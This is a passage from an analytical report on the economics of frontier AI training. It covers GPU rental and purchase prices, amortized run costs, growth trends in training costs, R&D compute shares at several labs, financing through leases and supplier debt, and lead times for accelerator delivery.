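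Rents have risen further since. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer. Rents for the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction. Nvidia benefits if people believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases. In March, SemiAnalysis was still hearing of customers renewing H100 contracts at the old rate.

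Other measures agree that rents rose but differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from the price tracker Ornn. They show that rents had risen since January 2026 by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports a much smaller rise for the B200 from another tracker, Silicon Data, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

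The sources disagree partly because they measure different kinds of prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared mid-October transactions with advertised rates, whose median was $3.53. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud (a company that mainly rents out accelerators), raised its list prices for short-term rental on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The most recent figures are the "implied" rents for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind them.

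| Dollars per chip-hour | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, March (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | – | – |
| Silicon Data, August (*Какая амортизация GPU?*) | just under 3 | 5.50–5.80 | – |
| Nebius list price, from October (Asianet Newsable) | 4.50 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Transactions, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | – | – |
| Implied rent, 28 November (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

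The lowest price on a comparison site is not useful for planning. In early September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed B200s from $3.06 an hour and H100s from 16 cents. These listings include spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. Nobody can assemble a training cluster from such offers. Spot prices can also be much higher. In March, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s.

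### The same run on Blackwell

A lab that orders chips in 2027 is unlikely to build its cluster from H100s. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 2.3 times the H100's speed, and at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is already running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but none of the price measures above includes it, so the table below compares the H100 and the B200. It assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilization and uses the November rental prices.

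| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours | Chips for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 401 million | 167,000 | $1.2 billion |
| H100, 8-bit | 201 million | 84,000 | $0.6 billion |
| B200, 16-bit | 176 million | 73,000 | $1.7 billion |
| B200, 8-bit | 88 million | 37,000 | $0.8 billion |

For a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every number in the table is ten times larger, so even B200s using 8-bit arithmetic would cost $8 billion to rent.

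The 8-bit rows are optimistic. Some training steps need higher precision, and 8-bit arithmetic doesn't speed up the chip's memory or network, so utilization usually falls. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed only 1.5 times the 16-bit peak for the one model in their sample that was trained in 8-bit.

At November rents, the B200 cost more than the older H100 for the same arithmetic. It is 2.3 times as fast, but its rent was 3.2 times as high. At Nebius's list prices, its rent is only 1.9 times as high, which makes it slightly cheaper for the same arithmetic. The H200 also rented for more than the H100 in November, at $6.88 an hour, though it has the same peak speed and only adds memory. Companies that serve large models to users value memory highly, and their demand probably drives these rents more than training does. SemiAnalysis also notes that H100s can give the best value for training.

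That doesn't help a new lab much, because in March half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no Hopper chips left, even for a customer who wanted only 64. The H100 rows show the cost of the computation for someone who already has the chips. A new lab that needs tens of thousands of chips at once will probably have to pay for Blackwell or Rubin.

A new lab may pay much less than the November rent if it signs a multi-year contract. IREN (2026), a Bitcoin miner that is becoming an AI cloud provider, announced in May that Nvidia would pay it $3.4 billion over five years for Blackwell chips in 60 megawatts of existing data centers. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 chips of the GB300, a liquid-cooled Blackwell system. At that ratio, 60 megawatts would support about 29,000 chips, and Nvidia would pay $2.70 per chip-hour. The real price is probably somewhat higher,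 because IREN's chips are air-cooled and the site may hold fewer of them.

This is one contract, signed before the latest price rises, with a customer that is also IREN's supplier and potential shareholder. Still, it suggests that a five-year contract can cost about a third as much per hour as short-term rental. At $3 an hour, the B200 run in 16-bit arithmetic would cost $0.5 billion.

### Three prices for one run

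The cost of a training run can mean three different things, so very different figures for the same run may all be right. The *rental cost* is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a market rate. The *purchase cost* is what a company pays for the whole cluster. The *amortized cost* is the share of that purchase price charged to one run, based on how much of the hardware's useful life the run uses.

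At about $60,000 per installed chip, the 167,000 H100s in the baseline cost $10 billion to buy. If the chips last four years and the run takes 100 days, the run uses 6.8 per cent of their life, for an amortized cost of $0.7 billion. Renting them for the run at the baseline price costs $1 billion.

The $60,000 includes the chip, the rest of the server and the network between servers, but not the building. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the price of a single chip by 1.64 to allow for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which brings a $30,000 chip to about $60,000.

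Electricity adds little to the cost, at $40 million to $100 million for 400 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that an H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per hour, including cooling and other equipment, at a price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. With power included, owning an H100 costs $1.80 to $2.00 an hour over four years. The rent also has to cover the building, staff, interest, idle time and the owner's profit.

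How long the hardware stays useful is disputed. If the purchase price is spread over three years, the run's share would be $0.9 billion, and over six years, less than $0.5 billion. Until late 2025, financial analysts criticized cloud companies for assuming six years. The rise in rents has since strengthened the companies' case. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would be if chips lost value evenly over six years, though the firm invests in AI and so has an interest in that conclusion.

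Cottier and colleagues avoid choosing a lifetime. They assume that a chip loses value because newer ones offer more for the same money, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After one year it is worth 72 per cent of its price. The cost of the run is then approximately

value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the same rate of loss on the scale of natural logarithms. For the baseline run on new H100s, this gives $0.9 billion, or $0.6 billion if the chips are a year old when training starts. The method gives sensible results when chips are plentiful. In 2026 it would have overstated the loss, because better chips came onto the market and the rents of old ones rose anyway.

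Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had an amortized cost of $40 million, including energy, and a purchase cost of $800 million. The purchase cost is usually ten to a hundred times the amortized cost. They also find that costs based on rental prices average about twice the amortized cost. But Epoch AI got $490 million for Grok 4 by both methods, so H100 rents in 2025 must have been close to the cost of ownership. The November 2026 rent of $2.95 is about 50% higher.

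Amortized cost is the most informative figure for an established company, which will use the cluster for other work before and after the run, but the least useful for a lab that wants to know whether it can start at all. A buyer has to find or borrow the whole $10 billion before training begins. A lab that rents has to commit less than that, but still more than the run itself costs. According to SemiAnalysis, most large providers want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three. Renting 167,000 H100s for a year at $2.95 per GPU-hour would cost $4.3 billion, of which the 100-day run accounts for $1.2 billion. The lab can use the rest of the year for experiments and later models.

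### The cost of a gigawatt

Companies increasingly describe their data centers by electrical power, which offers another way to estimate the purchase price. In August 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that building a gigawatt of data-center capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*.

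At SemiAnalysis's ratio, a gigawatt supports about 480,000 GB300 chips, so each chip costs $104,000 to $125,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than the B200. At 35 per cent utilization, 66,000 GB300s could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. They would need about 140 megawatts and cost $7 billion to $8 billion. The 167,000 H100s would cost $10 billion, excluding the building, and could draw up to 285 megawatts.

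So buying Blackwell chips saves money, even where renting them by the hour doesn't. Epoch AI likewise finds that computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

To perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 100 days, a lab would need 1.4 gigawatts and $70 billion to $80 billion, or half as much of each if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Huang spoke before memory prices rose, and a site with cheap land and an existing grid connection can cost much less than one that needs its own power plant.

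### How the cost of the largest runs has grown

Cottier and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of how fast training costs rise. From a database of models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, they selected the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. They estimated the cost of the chips, servers, network and energy used in each final run, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the cost. The amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs based on cloud rents grew 2.5-fold a year (2.1 to 3.1).

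The growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model, because an error that affects all the estimates equally, such as rents that are always twice the true cost, doesn't change it. The choice of models matters more. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so outsiders have to guess what they cost. Excluding models trained on them, costs grew about threefold a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), an earlier summary by the same team, covers up to 45 models and gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1 times a year.

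On this trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That forecast now looks too low. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million, so at that rate the most expensive run would have cost about $310 million by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, cost an estimated $490 million, which implies growth of 2.9-fold a year between the two models.

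Epoch AI's current estimate, updated in November 2026, is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with the other trends: if training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, costs should grow 3.4-fold. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, the largest run would cost about $3 billion at the end of 2026 and $15 billion in April 2028. At the older rate of 2.4, it would cost $5 billion in April 2028. These figures exclude salaries. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, including their shares in the company.

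The hypothetical lab is aiming for a smaller run. The next table gives the cost of that run on rented B200s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35 per cent utilization. It shows the cost first at $3 an hour, as in a long contract signed before the latest increases, and then at the November rent of $9.52.

| Size of run | B200-hours | At $3 | At $9.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.18 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
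| 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.35 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.4 billion |

The old rule of about $1 billion for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is near the middle of the first row and is still a reasonable planning figure. If 8-bit training works, it would lower all the costs by up to half, while a lot of reinforcement learning would raise them by a similar proportion. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, the same run should be about 1.7 times cheaper in April 2028. The lab should not count on that discount, because chip rents rose through 2026 even as the chips improved.

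## From the price of one run to a yearly compute budget

At late-2026 prices, renting B200s for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $0.5 billion and $1.7 billion, so a lab with $5 billion a year could pay for one out of its first year's budget. But paying for that run alone probably wouldn't get it a frontier model. The cost formula leaves out the experiments needed to find out which architecture to use, what data to train on and which settings keep training stable on tens of thousands of chips. Researchers run these experiments at increasing scales, and many lead nowhere. They also train models that the company never releases. R&D compute as a whole therefore usually costs several times as much as the final run.

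### The share that goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spent on R&D compute with what their final training runs cost. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Neither Chinese company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They took the FLOP for each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted them into dollars with the formula from the previous section. Because a company pays for compute some months before it releases the model, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later. The dollar figures for final runs in the following table are calculated from the shares.

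| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The shares look more precise than they are. Denain and Wu varied the price of a chip-hour, from $1.50 to $3.00, and utilization. In each of 50,000 simulations they applied one price and one utilization to all the models, so an error in either doesn't average out across models.

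MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for that cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, or 4 to 36 per cent of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments that led to them.

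Zhipu AI's share is probably too high. The company disclosed what it paid outside providers for compute, but not what it spent on its own hardware for research, so its true R&D spending was larger.

The shares may exaggerate how many experiments a new lab needs for one run. When a company's spending triples every year, many of this year's experiments are for next year's larger models. Dividing the cost of this year's final runs by this year's spending therefore understates their share of the spending that led to them. These companies were also developing several models at once, while a new lab may need only one.

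The shares measure money, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers look for errors. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of FLOP than of cost, but the share of cost is the one that matters for a budget.

### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

A company behind the frontier should need less compute for exploration, because it can copy known methods and distill the leaders' models. If so, it would probably put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI does.

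MiniMax fits this prediction and Zhipu AI doesn't. MiniMax allegedly distilled Claude on a larger scale than DeepSeek or Moonshot did, which would help explain its higher share. But excluding Hailuo removes most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

Data from more companies would help, but the share is an imperfect measure of what a follower needs, because a company that saves money by copying can spend it on other experiments and keep the same share. In dollars, the two followers spent far less on R&D compute outside final runs, about $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Zhipu AI, compared with $4.5 billion at OpenAI. But their models were also much smaller, and neither follower trained at the scale of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so these figures don't show that $200 million of experiments would be enough to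 prepare a run of that size.

A share of 10 to 23 per cent is therefore reasonable for planning. A lab whose founders have recently worked on a frontier model might manage with fewer experiments, which would allow a larger share. This would be risky, though, because the lab would learn of any mistake only after spending much of the cost of the run.

### What the leading labs spend now

OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 is an old benchmark. Anthropic has since published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. It amended the filing a week later to add third-quarter results (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The full-year figure for 2025 in the table below comes from a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes.

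| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Training, research and internal use (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least $1.20 billion |
| All of 2025 | $7.3 billion | – |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | – |

Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to research. The estimates in the last column are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access could have cost. For the first half of 2026, that leaves 66 per cent of the total. That share includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so the share for R&D alone could be lower.

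On these figures, the $5 billion lab would spend about twice as much a year on R&D compute as Anthropic did in the first half of 2025, and less than half as much as Anthropic did a year later. If two thirds of the third-quarter total also went to research, Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on it in three months, a rate of $26 billion a year. The $20 billion lab would also be below that rate.

However, the third-quarter figure overstates how much computing power Anthropic gained. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), $5 billion of the capacity came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic said were significantly more expensive than its multi-year agreements. A new lab in a hurry would have to buy in the same short-term market.

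Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent only $433 million in 2023. A constant budget would soon be small compared with spending that grows at either rate.

For xAI, SpaceX's prospectus reports capital spending, which means purchases of chips, buildings and power equipment, whereas Anthropic's compute expense consists largely of rent and similar charges. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the capital spending of SpaceX's AI business at $12.7 billion in 2025, out of $20.7 billion for the whole company. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) puts that spending at $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

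If the equipment lasts four years, the 2025 purchases cost about $3.2 billion per year of use, which is less than the $5 billion lab's budget. But xAI needed the full $12.7 billion up front. Not all of this spending was for xAI's models, because the AI business also includes the social network X (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026) and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies. Despite these purchases, Epoch AI estimates that xAI probably ranked only fifth among the frontier labs in computing power at the end of 2025.

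One training run can take only a small part of a leading lab's computing resources. Based on the data-center power OpenAI has disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The baseline run would use a tenth of them for 100 days, leaving the rest for experiments and customers.

### What the two budgets rent

At the baseline price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $5 billion rents 2 billion H100-hours, or about 228,000 H100s for a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 400 million hours, a fifth of the budget. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost twice the budget. With $20 billion a year, the lab could rent 8 billion hours. The smaller run would then take 5 per cent of the budget, and the larger run would take half.

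If final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending, the $5 billion lab can spend $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a year on them. At the baseline price, that pays for one run of about 2.4 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The $20 billion lab can afford a run four times as large, of about 1 to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The first lab can just about match the largest run with a public estimate, while the second can reach the lower part of the range for a tenth of the April 2028 frontier.

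By the same shares, a lab should expect to have spent between $4.4 billion and $10.4 billion in total by the end of a $1 billion run. That is 11 to 25 months of the smaller budget but only 3 to 6 months of the larger one. The richer lab is unlikely to be ready that soon, because researchers must wait for the results of one set of experiments before they can design the next. In the worked example, the $5 billion lab receives $6.25 billion in the 15 months before its run begins. If it could usefully spend all of that on experiments and then spent another $1 billion on the run, the run would be 14 per cent of the total.

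A lab starting now would more likely rent B200s. The next table shows what share of each yearly budget a run on B200s would take at the two hourly prices, keeping the previous section's other assumptions.

| Size of run | Price per B200-hour | Share of $5 billion | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $3 | 11% | 3% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $9.52 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $3 | 21% | 5% |
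| 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $9.52 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $3 | 85% | 21% |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $9.52 | 269% | 67% |

The hourly price affects the answer almost as much as the fourfold difference in budget. At $3 an hour, the $5 billion lab can run 10²⁷ FLOP and keep nearly four fifths of its money for experiments. At the November rent, the same run leaves only a third of its money for them. The richer lab can afford 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the low price, but at the high price it would have to cut its experiments drastically.

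### How long a buyer has to wait

A lab that buys its chips pays for several years of use before it can start. Let *N* be the number of chips the run needs, *p* the installed price of each chip, and *S* the lab's yearly spending on chips. During the run, the lab gives a share *f* of its chips to it and keeps the others for experiments. It therefore has to buy *N*/*f* chips, which cost *Np*/*f*, and at a steady rate of spending this takes *Np*/(*fS*) years. The last chips arrive one delivery lead time *L* after the lab orders them, so the total wait is

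*t* = *L* + *N p* / (*f S*).

For the baseline run, *N* is 167,000 H100s and *p* is $60,000, so *Np* is $10 billion. With *f* = 0.8, the lab has to buy about 208,000 chips for $12.5 billion. Spending that much adds 2.5 years to the wait at $5 billion a year, and about 0.6 years at $20 billion a year.

B300s arrive 26 to 40 weeks after they are ordered. If both labs placed their first orders on 1 January 2027, the $5 billion lab would receive its last chips between January and April 2030, and the $20 billion lab between February and May 2028. These dates exclude installation. The $5 billion lab would spend more than three times as long getting the money for the chips as waiting for delivery, so a faster supplier would help it very little.

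Newer chips shorten the wait. A lab could do the same run with 140 megawatts of GB300s, which cost $7 billion to $8 billion at Jensen Huang's price per gigawatt, or $5.3 billion at Epoch AI's lower estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data center. The spending term is then 1.3 to 2 years at $5 billion a year, or four to six months at $20 billion a year.

The formula also assumes that prices stay constant. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power each year, chips the lab orders later contribute more to the run. The spending term *W* = *Np*/(*fS*) then shrinks to

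ln(1 + *gW*) / *g*, where *g* = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40.

This shortens the time from 2.5 years to 1.7 for the poorer lab, but only from 0.63 years to 0.56 for the richer one, because the richer lab finishes buying before prices have fallen much. As with rents, the lab should not count on this gain.

A run can use 80 per cent of the chips and still take only 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute, because *f* applies only while the run lasts. For example, a lab with a constant number of chips that gives 80 per cent of them to a run for 100 days uses 22 per cent of its chip-hours for the year.

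A buyer can also use its first chips for experiments while it waits for the rest. In the H100 example, the $5 billion lab adds chips steadily for 2.5 years and accumulates about 2.3 billion chip-hours before the run. The run's 400 million hours are 14 per cent of the total, close to Zhipu AI's share. The $20 billion lab finishes buying so quickly that it accumulates only 570 million chip-hours before its run. The run would take 37 per cent of the total, far more than at any of the three companies. The richer lab may have enough chips before it knows how to use them, and would do well to rent extra capacity for early experiments.

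Buying chips from a constant budget works only if the target is fixed. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs ten times as many chips, so the spending term in the H100 example rises to 25 years for the poorer lab and more than six for the richer one. If the target grows fivefold a year while chips improve 1.49-fold, the cost of the required cluster rises from $10 billion today to about $34 billion a year from now. In that year, even the $20 billion lab buys only $16 billion worth of chips for the run. A lab that hasn't caught up within the first months would have to raise its spending or find someone else to pay for the chips.

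### Debt, leasing and supplier finance

The spending term is so long because the lab pays the full price of each chip at once. If lenders provide a share *d* of the price, the lab only has to save the rest, and the wait becomes

*t* = *L* + (1 − *d*) *N p* / (*f S*),

leaving aside the repayments that fall due in the meantime. With lenders paying 80 per cent, the spending term in the H100 example falls from 2.5 years to six months for the poorer lab, and from about seven months to six weeks for the richer one.

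In a lease, another company buys all the chips and the lab pays for them as it uses them. Suppose the lab repays $12.5 billion in five equal yearly installments. Each installment is $2.9 billion at 5.75 per cent interest, $3.2 billion at 8.5 per cent and $3.7 billion at 15 per cent. Electricity would add $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion a year. The $5 billion lab could afford the installments and electricity at any of these rates, so the interest rate matters less than whether anyone will lend to it. With a lease, the lab's spending would no longer delay the run, but it would have much less left for the building and for other compute.

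Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic solved this problem. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Outside investors then committed $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs for it. A company created for this purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

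The chipmaker Broadcom backs most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers any losses left on $30 billion of the loans, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. $24 billion of these loans pay 5.75 per cent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of debt, which Broadcom does not back, pays 8.5 per cent. The guarantee is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because the loans it covers are also repaid first.

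Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. That is convincing for a company like Anthropic, especially since investors assembled much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026. The outlook is less encouraging for a lab with no revenue, since even Anthropic, with billions in revenue, borrowed only 13 per cent of the money without a guarantee. A new lab would have to show lenders that its investors will keep paying for five years, or persuade a supplier to accept the risk.

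Suppliers have a reason to finance a lab, because they sell more chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Broadcom has announced a second deal, worth $63 billion, and that Anthropic can draw up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppliers also buy shares directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion worth when Anthropic listed in November.

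Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the suppliers' money comes back to them as payment for compute. The lab faces a more immediate danger: it must keep paying even if its model fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by one year could bankrupt a company that buys this far ahead. A new lab that leases its whole cluster takes a similar risk before it has released anything. It can limit its losses by signing a shorter contract, but short-term capacity costs more, so the same budget would pay for a smaller run.

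None of this shortens the delivery lead time. Anthropic's lenders release their $34.5 billion as the chips arrive, in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

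## How long accelerator orders take

A lab with the money for chips still has to wait for suppliers to make them. In November 2026, buyers of Nvidia's B300 faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks. That range applies to one product in one month, and it doesn't specify how many chips arrive at the end of the wait. To estimate a date from such a quote, the lab has to know its place in the queue and how many months the deliveries of a large order are spread over.

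### From signature to delivery

Nvidia designs its accelerators but leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies. A customer usually orders complete servers from a company such as Dell or Supermicro. Very large customers also deal with the Taiwanese manufacturers that assemble the servers, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Nvidia decides how many chips each of these companies receives, so when chips are scarce, an order may wait months before anyone starts work on it.

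The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, which takes months. Meanwhile, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. In the next stage, *advanced packaging*, TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method joins the processor and memory through very dense wiring. The finished package sits on a substrate, a layer that connects it to the circuit board. After testing, server makers add power supplies, cooling and network equipment, check the whole system and ship it. The GB300 system is a liquid-cooled rack.

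The B300's launch gives a rough estimate of manufacturing time. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Kicks off B300 Production Preparation in May* (2025) reports that Nvidia had moved the start of production up to May 2025. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the chip that September, about four months or 17 weeks later, according to a Reuters article cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：英偉達B300服務器在華售價翻倍至百萬美元* (2026). If later orders move through the factories at the same pace, a B300 order that takes 26 to 40 weeks spends 9 to 23 of those weeks in the queue.

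Complete racks took longer than single servers. In March 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025) forecast chip production by May but full racks only from the third quarter, because manufacturers needed time for testing and customer checks. *Nvidia Corp's GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year* (Kao, 2026) reports that mass production of GB300 servers began in the fourth quarter. Large deliveries can therefore come half a year after a chip is announced as "in production".

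### Which stage has been scarce

In 2023 and early 2024, the main bottleneck was packaging. In a spring 2024 forecast published by TechPowerUp, TrendForce expected monthly CoWoS packaging capacity to reach nearly 40,000 wafers by the end of the year, 150 per cent more than a year earlier. TrendForce said capacity could then almost double by 2025, with Nvidia needing more than half of it.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Christmas Present*, attribute Blackwell's repeated delays to problems with the silicon, the packaging and the backplane, which connects the boards inside a rack. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* notes that early shipments in 2025 were slow because the racks were hard to assemble. Manufacturers avoided some of these difficulties with the GB300 because it differed only modestly from its predecessor, the GB200.

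Memory became the tightest stage in 2026. Prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in servers, rose 75 to 80 per cent in the first quarter and could rise a further 45 to 50 per cent in the second, according to TrendForce figures relayed by ServerNews, a Russian trade site. ServerNews attributes much of the rise to demand for AI infrastructure. Nvidia responded by buying far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company told investors that the latest increase was mainly for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. About $203 billion of the total falls in the fiscal year that begins on 1 February 2027, the day the hypothetical lab would sign its contracts.

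Wafers also seem to be in short supply. Leon, in *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply*, cites industry sources who say Nvidia is moving wafers from gaming cards to data-center chips. Nvidia has reportedly told makers of gaming cards to expect 20 to 30 per cent fewer chips from November 2026 to January 2027. The company would have little reason to do this if only memory and packaging limited its output of AI chips.

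Suppliers are expanding, but much of the new capacity will come too late for an order placed in early 2027. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* reports that chip-testing capacity should double between 2026 and 2027, that the substrate maker Kinsus plans to more than triple its output for Nvidia by the third quarter of 2028, and that the packaging company SPIL expects its additional capacity to be ready by mid-2029. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain. That helps Nvidia's customers as a group but leaves less capacity for companies that make competing chips.

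### How quoted waits have changed

Delivery lead times have risen and fallen within months. The 2023 and 2024 figures in the following table are rough estimates that analysts and the press gave at the time. The October 2024 figure is how far ahead Nvidia had reportedly sold its Blackwell output.

| Date | Product | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | H100 | about 8 to 11 months |
| February 2024 | H100 | about 3 to 4 months |
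| October 2024 | Blackwell | about 12 months |
| November 2026 | B300 | 26 to 40 weeks |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 14 to 26 weeks |

For much of 2025, the wait for Blackwell depended on how quickly manufacturers could get the new racks to work, so lead times quoted in weeks were unreliable. In June 2026, analysts at the investment firm Wedbush heard that the B300 and GB300 were becoming harder to find, according to Barchart. Supply normally improves as a product gets older, and the analysts could not recall a shortage so late in a product's life since the Ampere and Hopper generations.

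Both November figures come from one article in the Taiwanese *Commercial Times*. According to IT之家's *AI 芯片挤占消费级 GPU 产能，英伟达被曝缩减 RTX 50 系列显卡供货量*, the article is dated 25 November and cites unnamed server manufacturers and others in the industry. Other outlets, including eTeknix, repeat the figures, but this isn't independent confirmation. Server manufacturers know their own order books well, but they also benefit if customers believe that chips are scarce and order early. Nvidia's public statements support the general picture but don't give a number of weeks. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, spoke of "demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

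The GB300 arrives sooner than the B300, even though both use Blackwell Ultra processors, probably because Nvidia prefers to sell whole racks. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：供應鏈尚須調校 增添Rubin延遲風險*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, says that Nvidia is actively promoting them. A lab whose building can supply liquid cooling might therefore save about three months by ordering racks.

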